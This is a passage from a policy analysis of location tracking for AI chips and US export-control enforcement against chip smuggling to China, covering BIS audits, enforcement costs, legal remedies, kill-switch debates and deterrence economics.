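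Alerts would probably save labor by helping officers choose which sites to visit. The May audit covered 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 of them, or about 6%, and couldn't complete another 94. In the illustrative example, 14 of 18 visits to unexplained silent sites, or 78%, would find diversion. Even if the true rate were a third of that, each visit would be more than four times as likely to find a violation as the audited checks. The comparison is rough, because those checks covered many kinds of goods and the 78% is hypothetical.

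BIS's current method of choosing sites also has much room for improvement. Analysts search millions of shipping records by hand and track candidates in spreadsheets, a task that a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Most of the analysts the auditors interviewed did not know about or use BIS's own targeting guidelines. One analyst looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another looked at shipments up to five years old. A ranked list of silent sites would give analysts a more consistent starting point.

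Alerts could swamp BIS if it received all of them unfiltered. If all 85,300 went straight to investigators, each would get about 570, on top of the 19 leads they already have. Analysts could cope better. At ten minutes per alert, they would need about 14,200 hours, or a year's full-time work for roughly eight people. But only eight specialists selected the checks in the May audit, so BIS would need to hire about eight more just to read the alerts.

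A more serious worry is that BIS has lost track of checks even when there were few. The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), examined 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years, fewer than 130 a year. BIS had left 99 of them open for months or years, and had never carried out 23 of the 99. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. The case management system couldn't send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether anyone had acted on it.

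The Russia checks had similar problems after the visit. When officers couldn't verify a buyer, analysts were supposed to add it to the watch list within days. Of 94 such buyers, analysts never added 15 and took more than a year to add another 23, with the longest delay reaching 706 days. BIS blamed the workload from the Russia sanctions. It also disputed the June audit's conclusion that its enforcement on China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of that work, but it accepted the recommendations.

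These audits cover 2020 to 2024, before the recent budget increase, and BIS may have improved since. Still, 130 checks a year is close to the 150 site visits in the capacity estimate, so filtering alerts well would not be enough if BIS handled the alerts left after filtering as it handled those checks. The 17 months between BIS's check on Megaspeed and the company's listing also suggest that faster visits would not guarantee faster decisions.

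### What a working alert desk would need

An alert desk would need analysts to clear routine alerts and engineers who can tell a network fault from tampering. It would also need agents to open cases and officers close to the sites. The agents and officers should have time set aside for this work, or their existing cases would probably crowd it out.

The desk's data system would have to combine chip identities, location replies, export filings and past inspections. According to the May audit, BIS's current case system can't merge data from several sources, and analysts' search tools can't use risk alerts to select checks. The new system should also assign every alert to a named person with a deadline, and notify a supervisor when the deadline passes. This modest feature would address the main failure the China audit found.

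Classification makes the data harder to combine. An alert would start as unclassified commercial data, while intelligence on the same buyer might be classified. GAO found that BIS kept its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified site that few staff at the Defense and Energy Departments could use. Some new BIS analysts lacked the clearance to search certain export systems themselves and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues gave them. At least some of the desk's analysts would need access to both kinds of data from the start.

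Foreign governments would have to agree on how quickly officers could enter a site and whether they could choose which servers to test. BIS normally notifies the host government or the company before a check, which gives a guilty owner time to prepare. An agreement could let BIS tell only the government and visit within, say, five working days. BIS already has enforcement partnerships with Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but these may not give it quick access. CSIS recommends data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with the main diversion hubs. Singapore would probably want US records in return, given its complaints about the Megaspeed case.

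The table's cost estimates are rough and based on BIS's budget requests. BIS asked for $106 million for 226 enforcement positions in fiscal 2026, or about $470,000 each. For fiscal 2027, it asked for $11.7 million for 38 technical positions, or about $310,000 each. The table uses the lower figure for both analysts and engineers, and its staff numbers are assumptions.

| Item | Number | First-year cost |
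|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 12 | $3.7 million |
| Engineers | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Special agents | 10 | $4.7 million |
| Officers in Southeast Asia | 6 | $2.8 million |
| Data system | 1 | $3.5 million |
| Total | 32 staff | About $16 million |

This total is about 13% of the 2026 enforcement budget and leaves out the trusted servers, which chipmakers might pay for. The data system is the least certain item, because BIS requested the $3.5 million for fiscal 2025 just to begin modernizing its technology, and a complete system could cost several times as much. Staffing is also uncertain, because BIS has not made a comprehensive long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to GAO, and did not give GAO the model behind its more recent staffing estimates.

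Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). The figures for fiscal 2025 seem to support him. BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in funding that year and generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures, according to its head (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). But in fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines came to only about $11.5 million. The largest recent penalties came from established companies, such as the $95 million that BIS imposed on Cadence Design Systems. An alert desk could do its job well and still lose money, because a shell company in Malaysia may have nothing left to collect by the time an officer arrives.

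## What can authorities do once a chip is found in a prohibited country?

US agents can't seize a chip in Shenzhen. US law allows the government to confiscate illegally exported goods, but a US warrant has no force in China, and BIS officers in Beijing need the Chinese government's permission to visit a company there. US authorities probably can't recover the chip unless its new owner sends it abroad, for example for repair. They can still punish the people who sent it, try to stop the next shipment and make the chip harder to use.

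The times in this table are rough.

| Option | Legal basis | Evidence needed | Usual time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the chip to its last recorded holder | BIS's power to demand export records | The chip's identity | Days with a registry, months without |
| Stop pending shipments | Powers to detain goods and suspend licenses | Reason to suspect a violation | Hours to days |
| Prosecute people within reach | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Proof of a willful violation beyond reasonable doubt | One to three years |
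| Impose a civil penalty | The same act | A violation, usually without proof of intent | Often years |
| Issue a temporary denial order | BIS regulations | Signs of an imminent violation | Days to weeks |
| Add a company to the Entity List | BIS regulations | Reasonable cause to see a significant risk | Months to more than a year |
| Ask a transit country to act | That country's own law | Usually signs of a local offense | Weeks to more than a year |
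| End repairs and support | The ban on servicing illegally exported goods | Knowledge of the violation | Days |
| Disable the chip remotely | No specific US law | No settled standard | Seconds, if the chip has the feature and is online |

### Tracing the chip and stopping the next shipment

To trace a chip, BIS needs its serial number or a signed reply. It can then ask each seller in turn who bought the chip, but US rules require companies to keep export records for only five years. An amendment Huizenga offered in June would make tracing easier by letting Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require anyone involved in making, selling or distributing the chip to supply that information.

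Authorities can sometimes trace a chip to a suspected buyer and restrict that buyer within months. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which US rules bar from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, the Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List about three months later. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. This trace was unusually easy because TSMC makes each design for a particular customer. Nvidia sells the same design to many buyers, so investigators need to identify the individual chip. The trace may also lead only to a shell company that no longer exists.

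Tracing a chip is most useful if its last recorded holder has more chips on order, which authorities can try to stop. BIS can detain goods at a US port, as it did in Atlanta in the Houston case, or tell a seller in writing that it needs a license to supply a particular buyer. It can also ask a seller to stop shipping, as it did when Supermicro stopped supplying Company-1. BIS often can't detain goods because they never enter the United States. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes a CSET researcher as saying that manufacturing abroad makes it much harder for US agents to intervene.

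### Charges, penalties and blacklists

Anyone who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty only 11 months after his first shipment. Prosecutions fail most often when authorities cannot reach the defendants. Ruei-Tsang Chang, one of the three Supermicro defendants, had still not appeared in court seven months after the indictment.

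Civil penalties are easier to impose, because BIS usually doesn't have to prove that a company meant to break the rules. The maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List. BIS could not easily have stopped a transfer inside China, but it could penalize the parent company, which had a business to protect. A shell company, by contrast, may have no money to pay a penalty.

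A denial order can bar a company from taking part in exports of US-controlled goods, and bar others from supplying it. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without warning the company. In April 2018 it imposed a full order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment that depended on American chips. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month, and in June it agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted. Smugglers can avoid a denial order by setting up a new company.

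The Entity List has the same weakness, and BIS can be slow to use it, as in the Megaspeed case. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also points out that companies can sell AI chips without a license to Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the list. Aivres had reportedly been a primary supplier to Megaspeed, and McGuire suggests Aivres may have kept supplying the company after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list.

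Asking a transit country's police to search a site works best while the chips are still there. Once the chips are gone, the country can still prosecute the intermediaries, as Singapore is doing in its server fraud cases. Transformer writes that those charges reportedly followed evidence that chips were going to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Requests to a transit country can fail if it finds no local offense, or if the two governments don't share evidence, as Singapore says happened with Megaspeed.

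### What is an alert worth in court?

An alert could help agents get a search warrant, but it might not be enough by itself. A US judge has to find probable cause, which roughly means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The law doesn't define that probability as a percentage. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog, the Supreme Court held that a dog's performance in training or testing can justify trusting its alert, and that the defendant may challenge that record. A judge might treat location checks similarly.

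The false-alert rate would then matter in court as well as at BIS. In the illustrative fleet of 2,000,000 chips, most alerts were false before the owners had a chance to explain them, so an agent's application to the court would be much stronger if it came after their explanations.

Agents would also need to search somewhere within US jurisdiction. Finding a chip in Shenzhen could help justify searching the email account of the California reseller that sold it, but not searching the data center in Johor that was supposed to have it. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint against ALX combined a failed BIS end-use check in Singapore with the company's payment and shipping records. In a similar case, an alert could be used in place of the failed check. If BIS only wants business records, it can issue an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause.

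At trial, prosecutors would have to authenticate the location record, which means offering enough evidence that it is what they say it is. Federal rules let them do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. For a signed reply, they would need:

- Nvidia's manufacturing records, to connect the signing key to one chip, and sales records to connect the chip to the defendant.
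- The trusted server's log, with the random number it sent, the signed reply and the time between them.
- Maintenance records, to establish where the server was and that its clock was accurate.
- An engineer, to explain why a 2 ms reply to a server in Hong Kong puts the chip within 200 km of it.

A qualified person can certify the logs in writing instead of testifying, though the defense can still dispute them. It could argue, for example, that someone stole the chip's key and sent the reply from another machine. That argument would be weaker for a reply from China than for one from Malaysia, because smugglers have an obvious reason to fake a location in Malaysia and hardly any reason to fake one in China. If the chip did not respond, the log proves only that no reply arrived.

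A chip's location doesn't prove that the defendant knew it would go there. A thief may have stolen the chip from an honest data center, or a customer may have lied to an honest reseller. Tech Policy Press argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context, and this is especially true in a criminal trial. Prosecutors would also have to show that no license covered the export.

An alert can help prove what a seller knew when it made later sales, though. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an export is going to the wrong place or user. Suppose BIS tells a reseller that 500 chips it sold to a Malaysian customer have replied from near Hong Kong. If the reseller then sells that customer another 500, it would have difficulty claiming that it had no warning.

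The buyer's promises could also become evidence. Under US rules, statements made for an export remain in effect, even if the buyer made them through a seller. A buyer that certified a site in Johor must promptly tell BIS in writing if it learns that the chips have gone elsewhere. If the buyer has received an alert and doesn't report it, prosecutors may find that failure easier to prove than the original conspiracy.

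### Ending repairs and software support

US rules forbid anyone, including a foreign company, to buy, sell, store, transport, finance, use or service a chip while knowing that it was exported illegally. Once Nvidia knows that smugglers have diverted a chip, it therefore has to refuse to repair it unless BIS gives permission. A registry would let repair centers check a chip's serial number before accepting it. An owner only has to notify BIS to send an illegally exported chip back to the United States, so a company that bought one by mistake can easily return it.

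BIS has used this ban against individual machines before. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of US controls, and warned that refueling or repairing them could also violate those controls. It identified the aircraft by tail number and could identify chips by serial number. However, many aircraft kept flying inside Russia with parts and maintenance from other sources.

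Operators of diverted chips can also get repairs and software without the manufacturer's support. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, with one handling up to 500 a month. Nvidia's basic drivers are free to download, so a customer who is refused support can still get them. Ending support would probably hurt most at large sites with new liquid-cooled racks, which are harder to repair than an eight-chip server.

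### Should anyone be able to switch off a chip?

Remote disabling is the only option in the table that could directly take away computing power that smugglers have already delivered. There is no public record of anyone disabling a diverted AI chip this way, but it has been done with other equipment. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had stolen farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. They took some of it to Chechnya but could not start it because it had been locked remotely. The thieves were reportedly looking for a way around the lock.

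A 2024 IAPS report described two ways to restrict chips whose location can't be verified. A region lock would disable them completely. A milder option would slow the connections between chips until the owner explained where they were. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires many chips to exchange data quickly, but each chip would still be usable for smaller jobs. Semiconductor Engineering reports that mature methods can restrict where a chip is used, but Nvidia would have to build such a feature into its products.

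If a chip's lock depends on a shutdown command, a smuggler can avoid it by keeping the chip offline. Going offline would not help if the chip instead needed a regularly renewed license to keep working, but a lost connection could then also shut down an honest owner's chip.

An expiring license would also lock many of the lawful chips that raised alerts in the illustrative fleet. Many of those were silent because they were spares or broken, so locking them might do little harm. But 9,900 were running and failed a check. If each rents for $2 an hour, shutting them down would cost their owners about $475,000 a day. Some customers might also lose work worth much more than the rent.

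In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia argued that a kill switch would help hackers because a single weakness could let them disable many systems at once, including medical scanners and air-traffic control. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

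These objections don't rule out tracking, because location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, as Transformer points out. A hacker who stole the keys Nvidia uses to sign its chips' firmware updates could already do a lot of damage, but a kill switch would add to the danger because it would have to work without the owner's consent. The risk to scanners would be smaller if the rule covered only data center chips, as Huizenga's amendment does, although hospitals can rent those too.

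IAPS draws a comparison with stolen phones. Mobile networks can refuse to connect a phone on a list of stolen devices without the holder's consent. The chip equivalent might be for Nvidia to refuse updates and online services to chips on a list of diverted serial numbers. That would be less powerful than a kill switch, but it would not require a new way to shut down the hardware.

Buyers' trust is harder to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had such features, but a real kill switch would confirm the suspicion and could worry buyers in friendly countries too. Transformer reports an argument that these buyers might turn to Huawei, but notes that Huawei was far behind in quality and scale. A government might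 still accept a slower chip if it feared Washington could switch off the faster one during a trade dispute.

Huizenga's amendment expressly does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, but it doesn't clearly forbid Commerce from requiring either under other powers, which the amendment preserves. A supplier that shut down a customer's chips without permission could break computer misuse laws, so it would probably need the customer's agreement in the sales contract, which a secondhand buyer might never have signed.

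Disabling chips in response to alerts seems hard to justify. An expiring license would work best against careful smugglers, but it would also do the most harm to honest owners. Slowing a chip's connections after investigators have confirmed diversion would be much safer, but the command to do so would not reach an offline chip.

### One alert, from failed check to decision

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 500 B200s, in about 63 servers, from a California reseller for $25 million. It declares a data center in Johor as their location, and the chips pass their monthly checks for six months. The company then orders another 1,000.

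1. **Day 1:** None of the 500 chips replies to the monthly check. An analyst treats them as one alert because they share a buyer and a site.
2. **Days 2 to 4:** Retests fail, although other owners' chips in the same building reply normally, so a general power cut is unlikely. On day 4, 20 of the missing chips send signed replies to a server in Hong Kong within 2 ms.
3. **Day 5:** BIS finds no license that would allow the chips into China. It tells the reseller to hold the 1,000 chips and searches the registry for the buyer's orders from other sellers.
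4. **Days 6 to 15:** BIS asks Malaysia for access without warning the buyer. An officer finds empty racks. If the officer had found 480 chips and a police report about the theft of the other 20, BIS would have treated the buyer as a victim and released the order.
5. **Days 16 to 30:** Nvidia stops supporting all 500 chips. BIS subpoenas the reseller's records, which show that a company in Shenzhen paid for the servers. Agents use the payments, the signed replies and the empty racks to apply for a warrant to search the reseller's email. It is too late for the reseller to earn credit for voluntarily disclosing the sale, because BIS has already opened an inquiry into it.
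6. **Months 2 to 6:** BIS decides what to do about the reseller. If the emails show that the reseller knew about the plan, BIS refers the case to the Justice Department. If they show only that it ignored obvious warnings, BIS seeks a civil penalty, which could be as high as about $50 million. If the buyer's documents would have fooled a careful seller, BIS may take no action, or send a warning letter, an option in its penalty guidelines as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

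BIS would propose adding the Malaysian buyer to the Entity List in all three situations, and Malaysia would decide whether to charge its directors. If none of the chips had replied to the Hong Kong server, BIS would still have had good reason to hold the 1,000 chips and propose the listing. But prosecutors would have needed other evidence, such as shipping records or a witness, to prove that the first 500 had reached China.

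## Would tracking work mainly by deterring smugglers or by detecting them?

US authorities can rarely recover a chip once it reaches China, so tracking would be most valuable if it deterred smuggling. IAPS argues that location checks would both deter and catch smugglers, but nobody has measured either effect.

Tracking would probably deter people who have a job or an established business to lose, but it would do much less to deter the owner of a shell company abroad. Against such an owner, it would work mainly by revealing missing chips in time to stop the next order.

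### When smuggling pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), analyzed crime as a gamble in which people weigh the gain against the chance and cost of getting caught. In a simple version, a smuggler goes ahead while

(1 − p)M > pL

where p is the chance of getting caught, M is the profit if the shipment succeeds, and L is the loss if it fails. Smuggling stops paying when p reaches M/(M + L).

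Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $10 million and sells them in China for $13 million. If getting caught means losing only the cargo, the smuggler breaks even on average when the chance of getting caught is 3/(3 + 10), or about 23%. If there is also a $10 million penalty, the break-even chance falls to 3/(3 + 20), or about 13%.

Margins in 2026 may have been much higher. This table treats the gap between US and Chinese server prices as the margin.

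| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium | Break-even, cargo lost | Break-even, cargo lost plus equal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Not given | Not given | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Late 2025, B300 server | About $570,000 | $500,000 | 14% | 12% | 7% |
| April 2026, B300 server | $1 million | $550,000 | 82% | 45% | 29% |
| June 2026, B300 server | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 175% | 64% | 47% |

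The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, the next two from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, and the last from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Reuters and the Financial Times give different US prices. With Reuters' $550,000, the June premium would be 100% and the first break-even chance 50%.

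Smugglers' profits are smaller than these premiums because they pay for freight and several intermediaries take a cut. If half of the April premium went on such costs, a smuggler who stood to lose only the cargo would break even at a 29% chance of losing it, instead of 45%.

The premium also depends on enforcement. If prosecutions scare off half the smugglers, prices rise and the other half earn more. Tracking that raised the chance of getting caught from 5% to 20% would have made smuggling unprofitable at late-2025 prices but not at April 2026 prices.

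The remote-access rule of November 2026 may have helped smugglers by making chips cheaper to buy. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that, within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. A smuggler who bought a $550,000 server at a 20% discount and still sold it for $1 million would have a margin of about 127%, and would break even at a 56% chance of losing the server.

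### Alerts that arrive after payment

The standard model assumes that a smuggler who gets caught loses the cargo. That is true of goods that agents seize at a port, but most location alerts would come later. If the first check is due 90 days after delivery, a broker could get the servers to Shenzhen and collect the money in the first month. The broker then keeps the profit whether or not there is an alert, and goes ahead while

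M > pL

where L now covers only penalties, prison and lost business. The break-even chance becomes M/L. With a 30% margin and a penalty equal to the cargo's value, that is 30% rather than 13%. At the April 2026 premium, it is 82%. If L is smaller than M, even certain detection wouldn't make the shipment a bad bet.

Penalties can be larger than this. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, over shipments worth $126 million. A penalty of twice the cargo's value would lower the break-even chance to 15% at a 30% margin and 41% at the April premium. But Applied Materials could pay the penalty and had a business to protect, which may not be true of smugglers.

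The alert comes after the Chinese buyer has the chips, and it doesn't recover them. Epoch AI points out that selling them isn't illegal inside China. Buyers worry about US sanctions, and The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books. They can still rent it from its owners.

An alert can stop a smuggler's next order, but the smuggler may start again under a new name. Suppose a shell company delivers $10 million worth of servers every month and earns $3 million on each delivery. The first alert comes after three months, when the company has made four deliveries and earned $12 million, and BIS then gets every seller to stop supplying it. If the owner needs a month to set up another shell company, tracking has cut the owner's income by only a fifth. If the owner needs four months to find a plausible site and win a seller's trust,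 tracking has cut it by half. Making it harder to start again could therefore matter as much as a faster alert. For example, a seller could deliver a new customer's order in stages and hold the later ones until the first chips have responded to a location check.

### Who has something to lose?

A server maker's employee should be fairly easy to deter. If smuggling would earn them a $100,000 bonus and getting caught would end a career worth $2 million, about a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to make smuggling not worthwhile, even without counting prison. But Wally Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, had far more than that at stake as Supermicro's co-founder. If the charges against him are true, having a lot to lose does not always deter insiders, perhaps because they expect to be able to manage the audits.

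A broker with an office in California can go to prison, but a foreign reseller is harder to punish. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, while a criminal case needs an indictment and extradition. A broker in Shenzhen may never pay the penalty or face trial, so L could be little more than the inconvenience of using a different company name. Much the same is true of a shell company's owner who lives out of reach of US authorities and keeps the money elsewhere.

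Tracking would probably be most effective at deterring data centers that expect to stay in business. Suppose an operator could make about $20 million by selling 500 B200s, bought for $25 million, at the April premium. If it expects $200 million in future profits from renting out Nvidia chips, and would lose all of that after an alert, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. These chips are also the easiest to track, because the operator has to connect them to serve customers.

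An operator that is about to fail has much less to lose. The November rule may have put some Asian data centers in this position, so BIS shouldn't assume that having a real building and business will deter an owner from diverting chips.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, if the penalty comes after the cargo is sold, doubling it deters a smuggler who cares only about average profit as much as doubling the chance of being punished. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on actual offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime more reliably than a harsher punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters much more crime.

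Most of that research is about ordinary crime, such as theft and drunk driving. Chip smugglers plan for months and some have lawyers, so they may weigh penalties more carefully than a car thief does. But US law already allows 20 years in prison for export violations, and raising that to 25 seems unlikely to deter someone who is willing to risk 20.

Certainty of punishment has been the weaker part of export enforcement. According to Grunewald and Fist, China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities detect about 25% of diversion, but this is not the same as a 25% chance of losing the cargo, which should stop anyone with a 30% margin. Detection here includes a news story about chips that reached China a year earlier. Epoch AI also notes that catching a repeat offender reveals older shipments, which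 have already made money by then.

To deter smugglers, alerts also have to lead to consequences. Suppose 80% of diverted chips raise an alert, BIS follows up half of those alerts in time, and 30% of the follow-ups have serious consequences for the smuggler. The chance of serious consequences is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. Better technology could raise the alert rate to 100% at most, which would increase that chance to 15%. Following up every alert in time would double it to 24%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that more investigators would deter more smugglers than more accurate location checks would.

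Deterrence also depends on how likely smugglers think they are to be caught. A new tracking law might deter them in its first year, before anyone knows how well it works, and then lose its effect if they hear that nobody follows up the alerts.

### How smugglers have reacted so far

Smugglers' clearest reaction to tracking is to look for the trackers, as the affidavit in the ALX case described. A Reuters report carried by Nation Thailand says that one person in the supply chain had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing covert trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. The people involved knew about the risk and chose to manage it. But this evidence covers only people who kept smuggling, and a reporter would have difficulty finding anyone the trackers scared off.

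Prosecutions seem to have had a larger effect. The Standard's sources said B300 prices in China rose sharply after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, as black-market supply dried up. The loss of Company-1 can't directly explain this, because Supermicro had stopped supplying it in August 2025, a month before the B300 began shipping. The charges may have deterred other smugglers. But Malaysia and Taiwan also opened investigations that closed some routes, and demand was growing very quickly. Prices had been rising since early in the year, and some Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

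Rental prices moved the same way. In 2024, GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cited a Financial Times finding that banned chips cost less to use in Chinese data centers than in American ones. By June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese rental rates matched or exceeded US ones. Smuggled chips had apparently become much scarcer relative to demand, but they hadn't disappeared. Stan reports that B300 servers were still on sale in Shenzhen in November.

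### Displacement to other chips and routes

Some of the smuggling that tracking prevents would shift to chips that aren't tracked. The price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell card for workstations, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 over the first half of 2026. Buyers were also modifying gaming GPUs to run AI models. Nvidia's location software doesn't support the A100, and a law limited to data center chips would probably miss workstation and gaming cards, so tracking could push buyers further toward these products.

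If tracking only pushed buyers from B200s to older A100s, it would still be a partial success. A buyer needs about seven A100s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one B200, and has to house and power all seven. The supply of old A100s is also limited.

Smugglers can also change routes in response to tracking. C4ADS calls China's ability to acquire restricted chips "sustained and adaptive" and identifies direct acquisition by universities and research institutions as one pathway. If tracking started only in Southeast Asia, smugglers could buy in Europe or the Gulf instead. Other buyers would rent chips abroad.

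Displacement is often smaller than people expect. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations. In a similar share, crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted. I expect more displacement for chips, because a burglar may give up, but a Chinese AI company still needs computing power and can pay a different broker to find it.

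### Announced or covert tracking?

The nearest comparison is Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars to combat theft. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car thefts fell sharply in large American cities after Lojack became available. Most of the benefit went to owners who didn't have the device, because thieves knew about Lojack but couldn't tell which cars had it.

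The effect was different when thieves could tell which cars had Lojack. In some Mexican states, Ford fitted it to certain new models. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro, in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), found that thefts of those models fell by about half, but that some of the theft moved to states without Lojack. Built-in chip tracking would resemble the Mexican program, because smugglers would know which models have it. It would probably deter less, because smugglers could stop the tracking by disconnecting the chips from the internet, while Lojack doesn't need an internet connection.

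Covert trackers could work more like the original Lojack if the government announced that it was using them but not where. If agents hid one in 5% of high-risk shipments and smugglers found half of the trackers, the added risk would be only 2.5% per shipment, too little to deter someone planning a single delivery. Over 20 shipments, however, a smuggler would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one tracker. Smugglers would also have to open and search every server, which takes time.

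Announced and hidden tracking could support each other. Announced tracking on every chip would deter established operators and force smugglers to keep chips offline, while a few hidden devices would catch some of the smugglers who did so. BIS could get a similar benefit without hidden hardware by publishing the rules for location checks but keeping its choice of inspection sites secret.

### What would a fall in alerts mean?

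If alerts fell after tracking began, people might have stopped smuggling or learned to evade the checks. Suppose investigators confirm 100 diversions in the first year and 40 in the second. If tracking detected 80% of diversions in the first year, there were 125 that year. In the second year, there could have been 50 diversions with the same detection rate, or still 125 with a detection rate of 32%.

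Counting every chip that failed to respond as an alert would stop smugglers from using the simplest form of evasion, which is disconnecting the chips. Forged replies, false repair records and unregistered chips could still keep the number of alerts low.

Random inspections are the most direct way to tell whether tracking works mainly by deterring smugglers or by detecting them, but BIS would need to do many of them. Suppose there are 10,000 sites and each diversion empties one of them. With 1,000 random visits, inspectors would expect to find about 12 empty sites if there were 125 diversions and 5 if there were 50. With 150 visits, they would expect to find about two and one, respectively, and BIS would learn almost nothing from the result.

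Evidence from inside China would be cheaper to collect:

| Evidence | If smugglers have given up | If they are evading the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for tracked chips | Rises | Changes little, unless evasion is expensive |
| Sellers with tracked chips in stock | Fewer | About as many |
| Newly acquired tracked chips in Chinese tenders and networks | Fewer | About as many |
| Large orders abroad from companies with no history | Fewer | About as many |

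Some of this information is already available. C4ADS traced restricted chips using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports another discovery made without a location alert. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". BIS could test that claim by counting how often such chips turn up each year.

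A rise in the price of smuggled chips could reflect deterrence or just higher demand. To separate the two, BIS could compare tracked chips with untracked ones, such as the B300 with the A100. If tracking deterred B300 smuggling, the B300's black-market premium should rise faster than the A100's. But some buyers would switch to A100s and push up that price too, so the comparison would understate the effect. Introducing the requirement in a few countries first would give a more reliable test, but smugglers could route chips through the other countries in the meantime.

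BIS would need figures from before the requirement starts, which may be around the end of 2027. It could begin recording chip prices and sellers' stocks in China now, while few of the chips on sale there have ever been subject to a location check.

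## Would chipmakers report the diversion they detect?

Under the leading proposals, the company that sells the chips would probably also run the location checks and tell BIS if it found credible evidence of diversion. BIS would then depend on that company to report missing shipments, even though it had made money from them and might hope to sell the buyers more.

Nvidia would probably stop selling to a customer it knew was smuggling. It is less certain to tell BIS promptly, or to look closely enough to be sure that a customer is smuggling.

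### When does a company "know" about diversion?

Many export violations depend on what the seller knew. As with the remote-access rule, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if the company willfully avoids the facts.

The rules don't express "high probability" as a percentage. In the illustrative fleet of 2,000,000 chips, about 19% of raw alerts were true, so a single alert would hardly amount to knowledge. But of the 18 silent sites whose owners had no good explanation, 14 were real cases. A chipmaker that kept supplying one of those sites would have trouble claiming it didn't know.

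Asking a customer for an explanation can turn an ambiguous alert into evidence of diversion, which gives a chipmaker a reason not to ask. If Nvidia never asks why a customer's 800 chips are silent, it has only the alert and can go on selling. BIS could call that willful avoidance, but this is hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires more than carelessness. A person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

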